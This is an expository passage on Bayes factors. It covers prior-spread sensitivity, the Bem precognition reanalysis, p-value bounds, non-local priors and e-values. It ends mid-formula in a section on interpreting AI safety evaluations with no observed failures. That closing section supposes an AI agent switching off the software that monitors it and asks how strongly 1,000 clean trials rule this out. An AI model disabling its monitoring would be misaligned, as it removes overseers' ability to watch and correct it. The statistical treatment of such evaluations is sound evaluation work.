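Defenders of the Bayes factor can answer that Lovric's two analysts did not test the same hypothesis. The observed z had a probability density of 0.065 under the alternative with τ = 0.8, 0.054 under the null, and 0.037 under the alternative with τ = 1.5. The data therefore favour the null over the alternative with the wider spread, but not over the one with the narrower spread. They also favour the narrower spread over the wider one by 1.8 to 1.

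The same kind of reversal occurs when the alternative has no spread. Eight correct guesses out of ten favour a success rate of exactly 0.8 over chance by 6.9 to 1, but favour chance over a rate of exactly 0.99 by about 11 to 1. Nobody regards this as a paradox, because 0.8 and 0.99 are different claims.

This answer is sound when somebody proposes the spread as a claim about the effect. It is less helpful when the spread is the software's default. Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro (2022), in *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor*, examined 73 psychology papers that used Bayes factors to test a null hypothesis. In 51, the researchers either gave no reason for their spread or did not mention it. In 44, they reported evidence for one hypothesis without saying that it was relative to another. A Bayes factor in such a paper still correctly compares two sets of predictions,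 but nobody had proposed one of the two. Readers will probably take the result as a verdict on the broader claim that there is some effect, and the original objection succeeds against that reading.

A default that nobody believes can still be useful because it is public, and an analyst who commits to it before seeing the data cannot adjust it afterwards to get a preferred answer. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a leading advocate of the default test, compared it to a flower in a desert in his reply to Simonsohn, and suggested that critics who disliked its colour plant their own. That is reasonable advice for a researcher planning a study, but it does not help the reader of a finished paper interpret a default that the researchers left unchanged.

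### How much the tails matter

Some advocates argue that the width of the default prior matters less than critics suppose. In *Concerns About the Default Cauchy Are Often Exaggerated*, Wagenmakers, van Ravenzwaaij and de Ron consider an analyst who thinks effects beyond 0.707 in either direction are unrealistic and excludes them from the prior. This removes half the prior weight, so by the bound derived earlier BF10 can at most double, for example from 3.5 to 7. In their worked example, which had a small observed effect, BF10 increased by a factor of 1.997.

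This argument holds even if nobody believes in the default, because it starts from a spread that a critic might prefer and limits how far the two answers can differ. But the limit applies only to cutting off large effects. In the Facebook experiment, the data would still favour the null by at least 17.5 to 1 after this cut, because most of the remaining weight would be on effects that are far too large. An alternative confined to effects between −0.1 and 0.1 keeps only 9 per cent of the default's weight, so switching to it could raise BF10 by a factor of up to 11.

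Doubling can also matter a good deal when the Bayes factor is close to 1, as in Lovric's example, or when an analyst multiplies the results of several experiments.

### The dispute over precognition

Bem's 2011 article reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and eight of the nine gave significant results. In the first, 100 people guessed which of two positions on a screen would hide a picture. They were right 53.1 per cent of the time when the picture was erotic, with a p-value of 0.01.

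Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, reanalysed the experiments with the default Cauchy spread, which then had a scale of 1. They chose it because they "did not feel qualified" to make more specific assumptions about how large a precognition effect would be. Of their ten tests, one favoured precognition by about 6 to 1 and three favoured the null by between 3 and 8 to 1. The other six favoured neither hypothesis by as much as 3 to 1.

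Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, objected that the default was wildly unrealistic because it put 57 per cent of its weight on effects of 0.8 or more in either direction, and 6 per cent on effects above 10. They argued that psychological effects are typically between 0.2 and 0.3, and that earlier studies of telepathy and of physiological reactions to future events had found averages of 0.18 and 0.28. They used a normal distribution centred on zero with 90 per cent of its weight on effects smaller than 0.5, which makes τ about 0.3.

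| Experiment | BF10, default Cauchy | BF10, narrower normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine multiplied | 0.63 | 13,669 |

In a typical experiment, the narrower spread multiplies BF10 by about three. Nine such changes multiply the combined Bayes factor by more than 20,000. This is how the two sides could disagree about whether the effect of the spread was modest or very large.

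Wagenmakers and colleagues reported that their conclusion held for a wide range of other spreads. Bem and colleagues replied that these were all wide Cauchy distributions, and that a Cauchy with 90 per cent of its weight below 0.5 gives a combined BF10 of 1,964. Wagenmakers and colleagues maintained in a published answer, *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, that their arguments still held.

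Bem and colleagues had the better case on the narrow question of the spread. Wagenmakers and colleagues had given a reason to expect small effects, although they used it only to explain why they doubted that precognition exists. They argued that a gambler who could foresee 53.1 per cent of roulette colours would bankrupt the casinos. Casinos still make money, so any such ability that operates in them must be too weak to beat the house, which requires a success rate of about 51.4 per cent. That rate corresponds to an effect size of about 0.11 in the units of Bem's first experiment. The default spread puts only 7 per cent of its weight between −0.11 and 0.11.

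But taking the casino argument seriously would not have helped Bem much. A normal spread with 95 per cent of its weight between −0.11 and 0.11 gives his first experiment a BF10 of about 1.8, close to the default's 1.64. The spread Bem and colleagues chose gives a higher BF10 because it puts more weight on effects of about the size he observed.

The combined figures also assume that the effect in each experiment is a separate draw from the spread. Bem and colleagues made this assumption when they multiplied the nine Bayes factors, which penalized the alternative for its width nine times. If all nine experiments measured one common effect, the alternative would be penalized only once. The combined result is about 6.5 standard errors from zero, and with a common effect even a normal spread with τ = 1 gives a BF10 of roughly 40 million.

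In *A Bayes factor meta-analysis of Bem's ESP claim*, Rouder and Morey argued that the default test was unsuitable for combining experiments and developed a version that could do so. They analysed different kinds of material separately instead of pooling them. BF10 was about 40 for emotional but non-erotic material, 3.2 for neutral material and 1.6 for erotic material. They considered even 40 far too small to overcome reasonable scepticism about precognition. The choice of which results to pool, and how, therefore mattered at least as much as the spread.

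None of the choices of spread would have changed the sceptics' minds. For illustration, Wagenmakers and colleagues gave precognition a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, and a Bayes factor of 13,669 raises that to only about 10⁻¹⁶. They also argued that Bem had explored his data before settling on his tests, a problem that no choice of spread can fix. New experiments were more informative. In *Correcting the Past* (2012), Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues repeated the procedure of Bem's last two experiments seven times with 3,289 participants and did not find the effect. Across all the attempts to replicate those two experiments, the average effect was 0.04, not distinguishable from zero. One of the two, Experiment 9, has the highest Bayes factor in both columns of the table.

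### Spreads from theory or earlier studies

The most direct remedy is to use a defensible spread. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, recommend basing it on earlier data, meta-analyses or theoretical models. They stress that the choice of spread matters more for Bayes factors than for effect estimates. A large sample makes the estimate nearly independent of the spread, whereas the Bayes factor remains sensitive to it.

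However, the spread takes on the faults of its sources. If earlier telepathy studies found effects near 0.2 because of loose procedures, a spread built from them predicts similar effects in new studies, and a new study with the same loose procedures would confirm that prediction. Published effects also tend to be too large, because journals prefer significant results.

A detailed spread also gives the analyst more to adjust. Herbert Hoijtink and colleagues, in *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor*, turned Bem's expectations into a narrow distribution around 0.25 and obtained a BF10 of 8.33 for data simulated to match his first experiment, where the observed effect was also 0.25. Bem and colleagues had stated those expectations, a range of 0.2 to 0.3, in their reply, after the results were known. Unless a researcher records the spread before collecting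 data, readers cannot tell how much the data influenced it.

### Calibrated scales

Hoijtink and colleagues also propose a way to set a default width τ. The analyst picks an effect size of interest, then chooses τ so that the Bayes factor is equally likely to favour the correct hypothesis whether the true effect is zero or that size. With 100 participants and an effect of 0.25, this gives τ = 0.225, and the probability is about 85 per cent in either case. For Bem's first experiment, τ = 0.225 gives a BF10 of 5.27, compared with 2.10 for τ = 1 in the same test.

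In terms of Lovric's equation, the method sets the value of z at the flip point. With 100 participants and τ = 0.225, that value is about 1.47, so any z further from zero favours the alternative.

The method chooses τ to balance two error rates, so τ no longer describes anyone's expectations about the effect. For 100 participants, the calibrated τ is 0.125 if the effect of interest is 0.2 and 0.90 if it is 0.4. For 36 participants and an effect of 0.4, it is 0.33. Two laboratories with the same theory but different sample sizes would therefore test different alternatives, and a researcher who added participants would have to change the hypothesis halfway through the study.

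Hoijtink and colleagues also want to replace verbal labels with the proportion of simulated studies in which the favoured hypothesis was true. For a BF01 of about 2.3, labelled anecdotal on the usual scales, they find that the null was true in about 90 per cent of simulated studies. With even prior odds, a BF01 of 2.3 implies only a 70 per cent probability that the null is true. The figures differ because the Bayes factor allowed for a spread of effect sizes, while the calibration brought back a point alternative by simulating every real effect at exactly 0.25.

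*Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* proposes another rule, which sets the scale so that BF01 is 19 when the observed effect is zero. With even prior odds, the null then has a posterior probability of 95 per cent. The rule is simple but requires extreme spreads in small studies. In the normal model, BF01 for an observed effect of zero is √(1 + k), so k must be 360. For 20 golfers, this means τ = 4.2, and their z of 2.5 would then give a BF10 of only 1.2.

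### Reporting the whole curve

An analyst who does not want to choose one width can report the result for all of them. Valen Johnson and two colleagues proposed this in 2023 as Bayes factor functions, and *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to more kinds of spread. A Bayes factor function shows how the Bayes factor changes with a quantity that readers can interpret, such as the most likely effect size under the alternative. The table of Bayes factors for the golfers at five values of τ was a rough version of such a function.

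Datta and colleagues give the example of a study with 100 observations and a z of 1. Their alternative has two peaks, equally far from zero on either side, and almost no weight near zero. As the peaks move outwards, the evidence for the null increases. BF01 passes about 2.7 when the peaks are at 0.12, 20 at 0.32 and 150 at 0.50. A reader who expected an effect of 0.5 therefore has strong evidence against it, while one who expected 0.1 learns only that the study was too small to provide much evidence.

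This is probably the most honest way to report a result to readers who disagree about the likely effect. They still have to decide which part of the curve applies to their theory. The curve also depends on the shape of the spread. For the same data, BF01 reaches 20 under a Cauchy distribution only when the scale reaches 2.6, far beyond any plausible effect. Quoting the highest point on the curve amounts to choosing the alternative after seeing the data.

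### Intervals in place of the point null

Other proposals change the null hypothesis. A peri-null hypothesis replaces the exact value of zero with a narrow distribution around zero. An interval hypothesis sets a boundary, such as 0.1, and the Bayes factor compares effects inside it with effects outside.

A peri-null changes little in a small study, as the ten guesses showed. If the null for the golfers is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, BF10 for τ = 1 falls from 4.3 to 3.8. In Lovric's example with 50 observations, the same peri-null gives a BF01 of 0.97 for τ = 0.8 and 1.73 for τ = 1.5, so the favored hypothesis still changes with τ. With very large samples, a peri-null limits the possible evidence for the null. When the true effect is zero, the Bayes factor approaches the ratio of the heights of the two distributions at zero. Here that ratio is 20, and more data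 will not raise BF01 above it.

The Bayes factor also depends on τ when the null hypothesis is an interval. Suppose an analyst gives the golfers' effect a single normal prior with spread τ and divides it at −0.1 and 0.1. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect outside those limits is 3.9 if τ is 1 and 0.86 if τ is 5. The analyst also has to defend the choice of limits, although they often have a practical meaning that τ lacks, such as the smallest improvement worth the trouble of training.

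The choice of hypotheses to compare can affect the Bayes factor more than the spread does. Wagenmakers, van Ravenzwaaij and de Ron found that their example data favoured an effect within 0.707 of zero over an effect outside that range by about 775 to 1. The same data favoured an effect within the range over an effect of any size by only 2 to 1, because "any size" includes the effects that predicted the data well.

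Questions about direction depend much less on τ. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* reports that the scale affects tests of a null value but not tests of what it calls informative hypotheses, such as a claim that one mean is larger than another. The golfers' results favour improvement over harm by 135 to 1 if τ is 1 and by 159 to 1 if τ is 5. Widening the spread penalises both hypotheses almost equally, so the penalty mostly cancels. However, an analyst who asks only about direction has assumed that there is an effect, and so cannot find evidence that there is none.

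### Refusing to average

Some statisticians avoid the spread altogether. In *Statistical Evidence* (1997), Richard Royall defended likelihoodism, whose central principle is that data favour one hypothesis over another if they were more probable under it, and that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. "There is some effect" does not give the data a definite probability, so Royall held that the principle does not apply to it. He thought the analyst should instead compare single values of the effect and report how the likelihood varies across them.

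Royall treated a likelihood ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence and 32 as strong. For the golfers, the effects with a likelihood within a factor of 8 of the maximum range from 0.10 to 1.02, which excludes zero. With a factor of 32, the range is −0.03 to 1.15, which includes zero. Anyone with the same data and the same model of the measurements will get these ranges, whatever they expected beforehand.

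In exchange, Royall gives up answering the question many studies set out to settle, whether there is any effect at all. He can say that zero is better supported than an effect of 1.5, but he cannot say that it is better supported than "some effect" or calculate the probability that an effect exists. His position has much in common with Smithson's complaint about the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, that data can favour the null over a spread but not over some of the values within it. A likelihoodist reports the comparisons with those values and omits the comparison with the spread.

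In a 2012 paper on the strength of evidence for composite hypotheses, David Bickel accepts comparisons between such hypotheses, but he represents each one by its best-supported value instead of averaging over all its values. He bases this on the principle of inference to the best explanation. On his measure, the evidence can never favour a claim over something that the claim implies. This avoids an odd result in the example above, where the Bayes factor favoured "the effect is within 0.707 of zero" over "the effect has some size" by 2 to 1, even though the first claim implies the second.

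The drawback is that vague hypotheses are no longer penalized. The golfers' results favour "some effect" over zero by the full 22.8 to 1, although nobody predicted an effect of 0.56. Results can never favour a point null over "some effect", and avoiding this was part of Jeffreys' reason for averaging. Bickel's measure can favour the absence of an effect only if the null is an interval, and even then the evidence grows slowly with sample size. If 20 golfers showed an average improvement of exactly zero, the evidence that the true effect lies within 0.1 of zero would be 1.1 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take at least 460 golfers.

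## The most that a small study can show about a point null

Analysts who disagree about the spread can still agree on an upper limit for BF10. For any result, some spread in a given class produces the largest BF10, and if that value is small, nobody who accepts the class can claim strong evidence against the null. Statisticians often express the limit as a minimum Bayes factor, the smallest value BF01 can take. As already shown, BF10 for the golfers' result could not exceed 22.8 for any alternative, or 5.5 for a normal spread centred on zero.

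### Bounds that need only a p-value

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage published the most generous bound in 1963. It is the likelihood ratio for the observed mean, which no spread can beat:

BF10 ≤ exp(z²/2)

Only an analyst who had named the observed mean in advance could claim the full amount.

Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, derived smaller maximum values of BF10 for narrower classes of spread. If the spread must be symmetric about zero, the best one puts half its weight on the observed mean and half on its mirror image. The data are so improbable under the mirror image that this half adds almost nothing, which roughly halves the maximum. They then added the requirement that the weight never rise with distance from zero, so that it isn't concentrated on a particular effect size away from zero. Every spread of this kind is a mixture of uniform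 distributions centred on zero, so the best one is uniform. For the golfers it runs from −0.78 to 0.78 and gives a BF10 of 6.9.

Normal spreads centred on zero are a smaller class again. The best width makes 1 + k equal to z², and putting that into the normal formula gives, for z above 1 or below −1,

BF10 ≤ exp[(z² − 1)/2] / |z|

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, took a different route and modelled the p-value itself. When the null is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so its density is 1. When there is an effect, small p-values are more common, which they represented with the density ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values mean more crowding near zero. This density is also the Bayes factor, because the density under the null is 1. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives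 ξ = −1/ln p, and substituting that value gives

BF10 ≤ 1/(−e · p · ln p)

for p below 1/e, or about 0.37.

| Alternatives allowed | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any spread | 6.8 | 28 | 51 | 224 |
| Any symmetric spread | 3.4 | 14 | 26 | 112 |
| Symmetric, never rising away from zero | 2.4 | 8.1 | 14 | 55 |
| Normal, centred on zero | 2.1 | 6.5 | 11 | 41 |
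| 1/(−e · p · ln p) | 2.5 | 8.0 | 14 | 53 |

Converting a p-value of 0.05 into odds of 20 to 1 against the null therefore overstates even the largest bound by a factor of three. In the last three rows, a p-value of 0.05 is "not worth more than a bare mention" on Jeffreys' scale.

Sellke and colleagues illustrate the point with a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the drugs with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23 per cent have a negligible effect, and the share is typically closer to 50 per cent. This is because such p-values are uncommon whatever the size of the effect. The share of p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 is 1 per cent when the null is true and at most 3.7 per cent when it is false. It can't go higher because an effect large enough to regularly produce significant results also puts most p-values well below 0.04.

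The formula in the last row needs only a p-value, but it is not a limit for every spread, as the first two rows show. It can also be slightly too low in one-sided tests. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, analyse a vaccine trial in Thailand in which 51 people in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group became infected with HIV, out of about 8,200 in each. The one-sided p-value was 0.02, for which the formula gives 4.7. The best spread that never rises away from zero gives 5.6, and the best single value gives 8.3. A spread based on what the study team had expected gives 4.0.

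All of these numbers are ceilings, and the actual Bayes factor can be far lower. In another of Bayarri and colleagues' examples, a single observation comes from a normal distribution whose variance is 1 under the null and 1.1 under the alternative. An observation with a p-value of 0.001 has a ceiling of 53, but BF10 is only 1.6, because the two hypotheses predict nearly the same data. Bayarri and colleagues also discuss an experiment that one of them ran on 71 Asian-American students. Students who had first answered questions about their family background were more willing to wait for a larger payment, with a p-value of 0.001. But the study had only a 19 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the usual size for such experiments, so they think the actual Bayes factor is probably far below the ceiling of 53.

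### Whether the bounds depend on a prior for the null

Defenders of significance tests object that Bayesian critics get these results by giving the null a large prior probability. They argue that a prior of one half keeps the null's posterior probability high, and that the critics then fault the p-value for being smaller. The objection has some force against claims about posterior probabilities, such as the figure of 23 per cent for the drug trials, which assumes that half the drugs were ineffective.

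The bounds in the table do not depend on that assumption, because they apply to the Bayes factor, which leaves out the prior probability of the null, and 6.8 is a likelihood ratio. Berger and Sellke also calculated that an analyst would have to give the null a prior probability of only 0.15, and then choose the symmetric spread that most favours an effect, for the posterior probability of the null to match a p-value of 0.05.

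The objection is stronger when it concerns the choice of question. The bounds apply when the null is an exact value or very close to one, which Sellke and colleagues take to mean within a quarter of a standard error, or about 0.056 for 20 golfers. Bayarri and colleagues contrast two cancer studies. One adds steroids to chemotherapy, which might well achieve nothing, so it makes sense to test whether the difference is zero. The other compares chemotherapy with a new radiation treatment. There is no reason to expect exactly equal results from these, so the useful question is which treatment is better.

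The conflict largely disappears for questions of direction. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, restate a result that goes back to Jeffreys: if the prior is symmetric and gives zero no special weight, the one-sided p-value is roughly the posterior probability that the effect has the opposite sign. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 then gives odds of 39 to 1 on the direction of the effect, but at most 6.8 to 1 that there is an effect at all.

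### Why the ceiling is higher in smaller samples

The normal formulas treat the standard deviation as known. In most small studies the researcher has to estimate it from the same data, and the test statistic t then follows a distribution with heavier tails than the normal. Held and Ott (2016), in *How the Maximal Evidence of p-Values Against Point Null Hypotheses Depends on Sample Size*, found that in this situation the maximum evidence for a given p-value increases as the sample shrinks. For a single mean, with normal spreads centred on zero and the usual vague prior for the standard deviation, the ceiling is

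BF10 ≤ (1/|t|) · [(1 + t²/ν) / (1 + 1/ν)]^(n/2)

where ν is n − 1 and t is above 1 or below −1.

| Sample size | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 12 | 112 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 69 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 53 |
| Very large | 2.1 | 6.5 | 41 |

The p-value measures the area of the null distribution beyond the observed t, whereas the Bayes factor uses the height of the curve at t. With five observations, the null distribution has long, low tails, so a p-value of 0.05 requires a t of 2.78, where the height is 0.026. With a very large sample, the same p-value requires a t of only 1.96, where the height is 0.058. The null therefore predicted the observed value less well in the small study, although the p-value is the same. Held (2017), in *What's the evidence?*, reports the same pattern for Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions.

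This is no reason to run small studies. The comparison holds the p-value fixed, and to reach the same p-value, five golfers need an observed effect of 1.24 standard deviations, while 20 golfers need 0.47. If the true effect is 0.5, five golfers will produce a p-value below 0.05 about 14 per cent of the time, and 20 golfers about 56 per cent. An analyst also reaches the ceiling only by happening to choose the best width. For five golfers that width is τ = 1.16, which is a bold prediction of how much imagining a golf swing helps.

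The same p-value is also weaker evidence against the null in a larger sample for another reason, which underlies the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. If the alternative's prior has a fixed width, the penalty for that width grows with the sample size. Aust and colleagues revive Jeffreys' approximation for the Bayes factor in favor of the null, BF01 ≈ 3p√n, which holds for p below 0.10 when the prior is about as informative as one observation. With a p-value of 0.05, the data then favor the alternative by a factor of about 2 with ten observations, but favor the null by a factor of 1.5 with 100. Across 704 published t-tests, they found that a fuller version of the approximation differed from the default Bayes factor by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples.

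### Ceilings fixed by the design

When each trial can only succeed or fail, an experimenter can calculate an upper limit on BF10 before collecting any data. No hypothesis can give the data a probability above 1, so BF10 can't exceed 1 divided by the probability of the data under the null. For m guesses with a 50 per cent chance rate, each possible sequence has a probability of 1/2^m under the null, so the limit is 2^m. With three guesses, BF10 can't exceed 8, however well the guesser does and whatever the alternative.

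Only the alternative "always succeeds" reaches this ceiling. The table gives BF10 for an unbroken run of successes under four alternatives.

| Successes in a row | Always succeeds | Exactly 0.8 | Equal weights, 0.5 to 1 | Equal weights, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 64 | 17 | 18 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 128 | 27 | 32 | 16 |

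If the alternative gives equal weight to all success rates, a perfect run must last seven trials for BF10 to exceed 10, compared with four trials if the alternative is that every trial succeeds. When the alternative is close to chance, even a perfect run in a small study is weak evidence against the null. In an example from Aust and colleagues, five heads in five tosses favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by 32 to 1, but favour a coin slightly biased towards heads, with a rate of about 0.515, by only 1.17 to 1.

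"Always succeeds" needs so few trials because it is a risky hypothesis, which a single failure would refute. A failure does not refute the spread from 0 to 1, but it then takes ten successes in 11 trials for BF10 to pass 10. A guesser with a true success rate of 0.8 gets seven out of seven only 21 per cent of the time, and six out of seven gives a BF10 of just 2.3 with equal weights. So an experiment with seven trials can produce strong evidence but is unlikely to.

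A lower chance rate raises the maximum BF10 that a study of a given size can reach. If blind guessing succeeds one time in four, two successes in a row give a BF10 of 16 for the alternative "always succeeds". An alternative that gives equal weight to all success rates from 0 to 1 reaches 16 after three successes in a row.

### Evidence for the null grows slowly

For normal measurements such as the golfers' improvements, the sample size puts no ceiling on the evidence against the null, because z can be arbitrarily large. The evidence in favour of the null does have a ceiling. The most favourable result is an observed mean of exactly zero, which gives

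BF01 = √(1 + nτ²)

With 20 golfers and τ = 0.5, the largest possible BF01 is 2.4, so the study cannot provide even moderate evidence that imagining the swing does nothing when the alternative has this spread. A BF01 of 3 requires 32 golfers and a BF01 of 10 requires 396, even if the observed mean is exactly zero. With ordinary sampling error, the average log Bayes factor reaches the equivalent of 10 in favour of a true null only after about 1,080 observations. If the true effect is 0.5, the average log Bayes factor for the same spread reaches the equivalent of 10 in favour of the alternative after 27 observations.

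The guessing task has the same asymmetry. With equal weights on all success rates, seven guesses can be enough for a BF10 of 10. Reaching a BF01 of 10 takes at least 156 guesses, and with 156, exactly half must be right.

The Bayes factor in favor of the null grows slowly because the alternative includes small effects, which predict an observed mean near zero almost as well as the null does.

With a wider spread, fewer golfers can give the same BF01, but the null is then being compared with a different theory. With τ = 2, 25 golfers can give a BF01 of 10 against a theory that predicts improvements of about two standard deviations.

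### Spreads with no weight at zero

Another way to speed up the evidence for a null is to remove the small effects from the alternative. A non-local prior is a spread whose density falls to zero at the null value, like the two-peaked alternative that Datta and colleagues used for their Bayes factor function. Valen Johnson and David Rossell analysed such priors in a 2010 paper. One of the simplest, the normal-moment prior, multiplies a normal density by the squared effect:

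π(μ) = (μ²/τ²) × the density of N(0, τ²) at μ

For an observed mean of zero, the moment prior gives BF01 = (1 + nτ²)^(3/2), the cube of the result for a normal spread with the same τ. Using the same τ overstates the moment prior's advantage, because multiplying by μ² moves weight away from zero and triples the variance. A fairer comparison sets τ to 0.29 for the moment prior, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the normal spread above. Twenty golfers with an average improvement of zero then give a BF01 of 4.4 instead of 2.4, and reaching 10 takes 44 golfers instead of 396.

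The difference grows with the sample size. Datta and colleagues report that when the null is true, BF10 falls in proportion to 1/√n for ordinary spreads and to 1/n^(3/2) for this moment prior. For the inverse-moment prior, which they use in their example, BF10 falls exponentially in √n.

A non-local prior can also strengthen the evidence for an effect. For the golfers' original result (z = 2.5), the moment prior gives a BF10 of 7.9, compared with 5.5 for the normal spread. The value of 7.9 exceeds Berger and Sellke's limit of 6.9 because that limit applies only to priors whose weight never rises away from zero, and the moment prior rises to peaks at −0.41 and 0.41.

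The moment prior relies on a strong assumption that small effects are unlikely. It puts only 1 per cent of its weight between −0.1 and 0.1, compared with 16 per cent for the normal spread. If 100 golfers improve by exactly 0.1 on average, the moment prior gives a BF01 of 9.6 in favour of no effect, and the normal spread gives 3.2. The 9.6 is serious evidence for someone who expected an effect of about 0.4, but it does not count against an effect of 0.1, because the data are more probable under that effect than under zero. Non-local priors therefore suit researchers who can defend a minimum size for the effect, such as the smallest benefit consistent with the theory behind a treatment.

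Non-local priors also do little for very small studies. Datta and colleagues compared four kinds of spread by the average posterior probability each gave to the true hypothesis. The non-local priors did clearly better only when the middle half of the spread covered more than about five standard errors. For 20 golfers, the middle half would have to run from about −0.56 to 0.56 or wider. When it was much narrower than five standard errors, none of the four gave convincing evidence on average.

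### How often a true null yields a large Bayes factor

Before any data arrive, a different kind of limit applies. If the null is a simple hypothesis and is true, the probability that BF10 will reach k is at most 1/k, provided that the analyst fixed the spread in advance. To prove this, let A be the set of all possible results with a BF10 of k or more. Each result in A is at least k times as probable under H1 as under H0. Adding up the probabilities over A gives

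P(A | H0) ≤ P(A | H1)/k ≤ 1/k

because P(A | H1) cannot exceed 1. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

The true probability sometimes equals the limit. Four successes in a row give "always succeeds" a BF10 of 16, and their probability under chance is 1/16. More often the true probability is much lower than the limit. For 20 golfers and τ = 0.5, BF10 reaches 10 only if z is above 2.77 or below −2.77, which happens 0.6 per cent of the time when the null is true.

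The same limit holds under optional stopping, where a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. Suppose the researcher recalculates BF10 after every observation and stops if it reaches k. We can group the possible sequences of data by the observation at which BF10 first reaches k. By the argument above, each group's probability under H0 is at most 1/k of its probability under H1. The groups do not overlap, so their probabilities add up, and the total under H1 cannot exceed 1. The chance under H0 that BF10 will ever reach k is therefore at most 1/k, however many observations the researcher makes. This is a case of Ville's inequality.

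With ordinary p-values, ten equally spaced checks at the 0.05 level raise the chance of a false rejection to about 19 per cent, and a researcher who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get one. Bayarri and colleagues explain that the stopping rule does not change the Bayes factor, because it multiplies the probability of the data by the same amount under both hypotheses and cancels out. They warn that the stopping rule can affect the 1/(−e · p · ln p) bound, because the bound requires a valid p-value.

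The proof also requires H1 to stay the same at every check. If an analyst picks the best single value again at each check, the Bayes factor will eventually exceed any k, because z will eventually exceed any number. The guarantee also fails if the default width changes with the sample size, as the calibrated width of Hoijtink and colleagues does.

Bayes factors with this property belong to a larger family called e-values, which are statistics that are never negative and whose average under the null is at most 1. BF10 qualifies because multiplying each result's BF10 by the result's probability under H0 gives its probability under H1, and the probabilities under H1 add up to at most 1. An e-value is like the money a gambler holds after starting with £1 and betting against the null at fair odds. If the null is true, the gambler cannot expect a profit, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £20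 is at most one in 20. The e-values of independent studies can be multiplied, just as the gambler can stake the winnings from one study on the next. An e-value needs no spread, so a statistician who rejects Bayesian priors can still use one.

The guarantee assumes that the null hypothesis describes the whole experiment correctly. If the person guessing can see a reflection of the screen, a BF10 of 100 may be common without any precognition. When the null allows several parameter values, the guarantee also requires the average BF10 to be at most 1 under each of them, and a Bayes factor that averages over the null may not meet this requirement.

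It also does not limit how often a real effect will produce evidence for the null. If true effects were drawn from the spread, the same proof with the hypotheses exchanged would limit the chance of a BF01 of k or more to 1/k. That limit does not apply to a particular effect. With τ = 1, a true effect of 0.1 and 100 observations, BF01 reaches 3 in about 71 per cent of studies.

The proportion of strong results that are false can be much higher than 1/k, which is the limit on the chance of getting a BF10 of k or more when the null is true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which ten are correct, and the chance of a BF10 of 10 or more under a true null is at its maximum of one in ten. On average, 99 false ideas will reach that threshold, alongside at most ten correct ones. The limit also applies to each test separately. If a laboratory runs 20 independent tests of true nulls, the chance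 that at least one gives a BF10 of 20 or more can be as high as 64 per cent, so a reader who sees only that result cannot rely on the limit of one in 20.

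## What a test with no observed failures establishes

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 1,000 separate tasks and finds that it never switches off the software that monitors it. People use results like this to support three different claims: that the behaviour is absent, so its rate p is exactly zero; that p is below some limit, such as 1 in 100; and that the agent will not switch off the monitoring software in its next 1,000 uses. The same trials can be strong evidence for one of these claims and weak evidence for another.

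We assume for now that every trial has the same chance p of showing the behaviour, that the trials are independent, and that the tests resemble real use.

### Evidence that the behaviour is absent

If the behaviour is absent, a clean sheet is certain. If its rate is p, each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The alternative, that the behaviour occurs at some rate above zero, is composite, so its marginal likelihood is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the spread. The Bayes factor for absence is therefore

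BF01 = 1 / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ π(p) dp

With equal weight on all rates from 0 to 1, the integral is 1/(n + 1) and BF01 is n + 1. Nine trials without a failure give a BF01 of 10, whereas the guessing task took at least 156 guesses to give equally strong evidence that a guesser performs at chance. Evidence for the null builds up faster here because the null rate, zero, is at the edge of the scale. The range of rates that predict the data almost as well as the null shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n when the null is in the middle.

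With a uniform prior on the failure rate, 1,000 clean trials give a BF01 of 1,001, which is decisive on Jeffreys's scale. But this prior puts 99 per cent of its weight on rates above 1 in 100, and half on rates above 1 in 2. Most of the evidence is therefore against the agent switching off its monitor very often, which nobody suspected it of doing.

Someone who worries about rare behaviour might think a rate near 1 in 100,000 as plausible as one near 1 in 10. A spread that is even in log p expresses this by giving the same weight to every tenfold range. If it runs from one in a million to 1, its density is 1/(p ln 10⁶), and as long as n is far below a million the average likelihood is close to

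[ln 10⁶ − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)] / ln 10⁶

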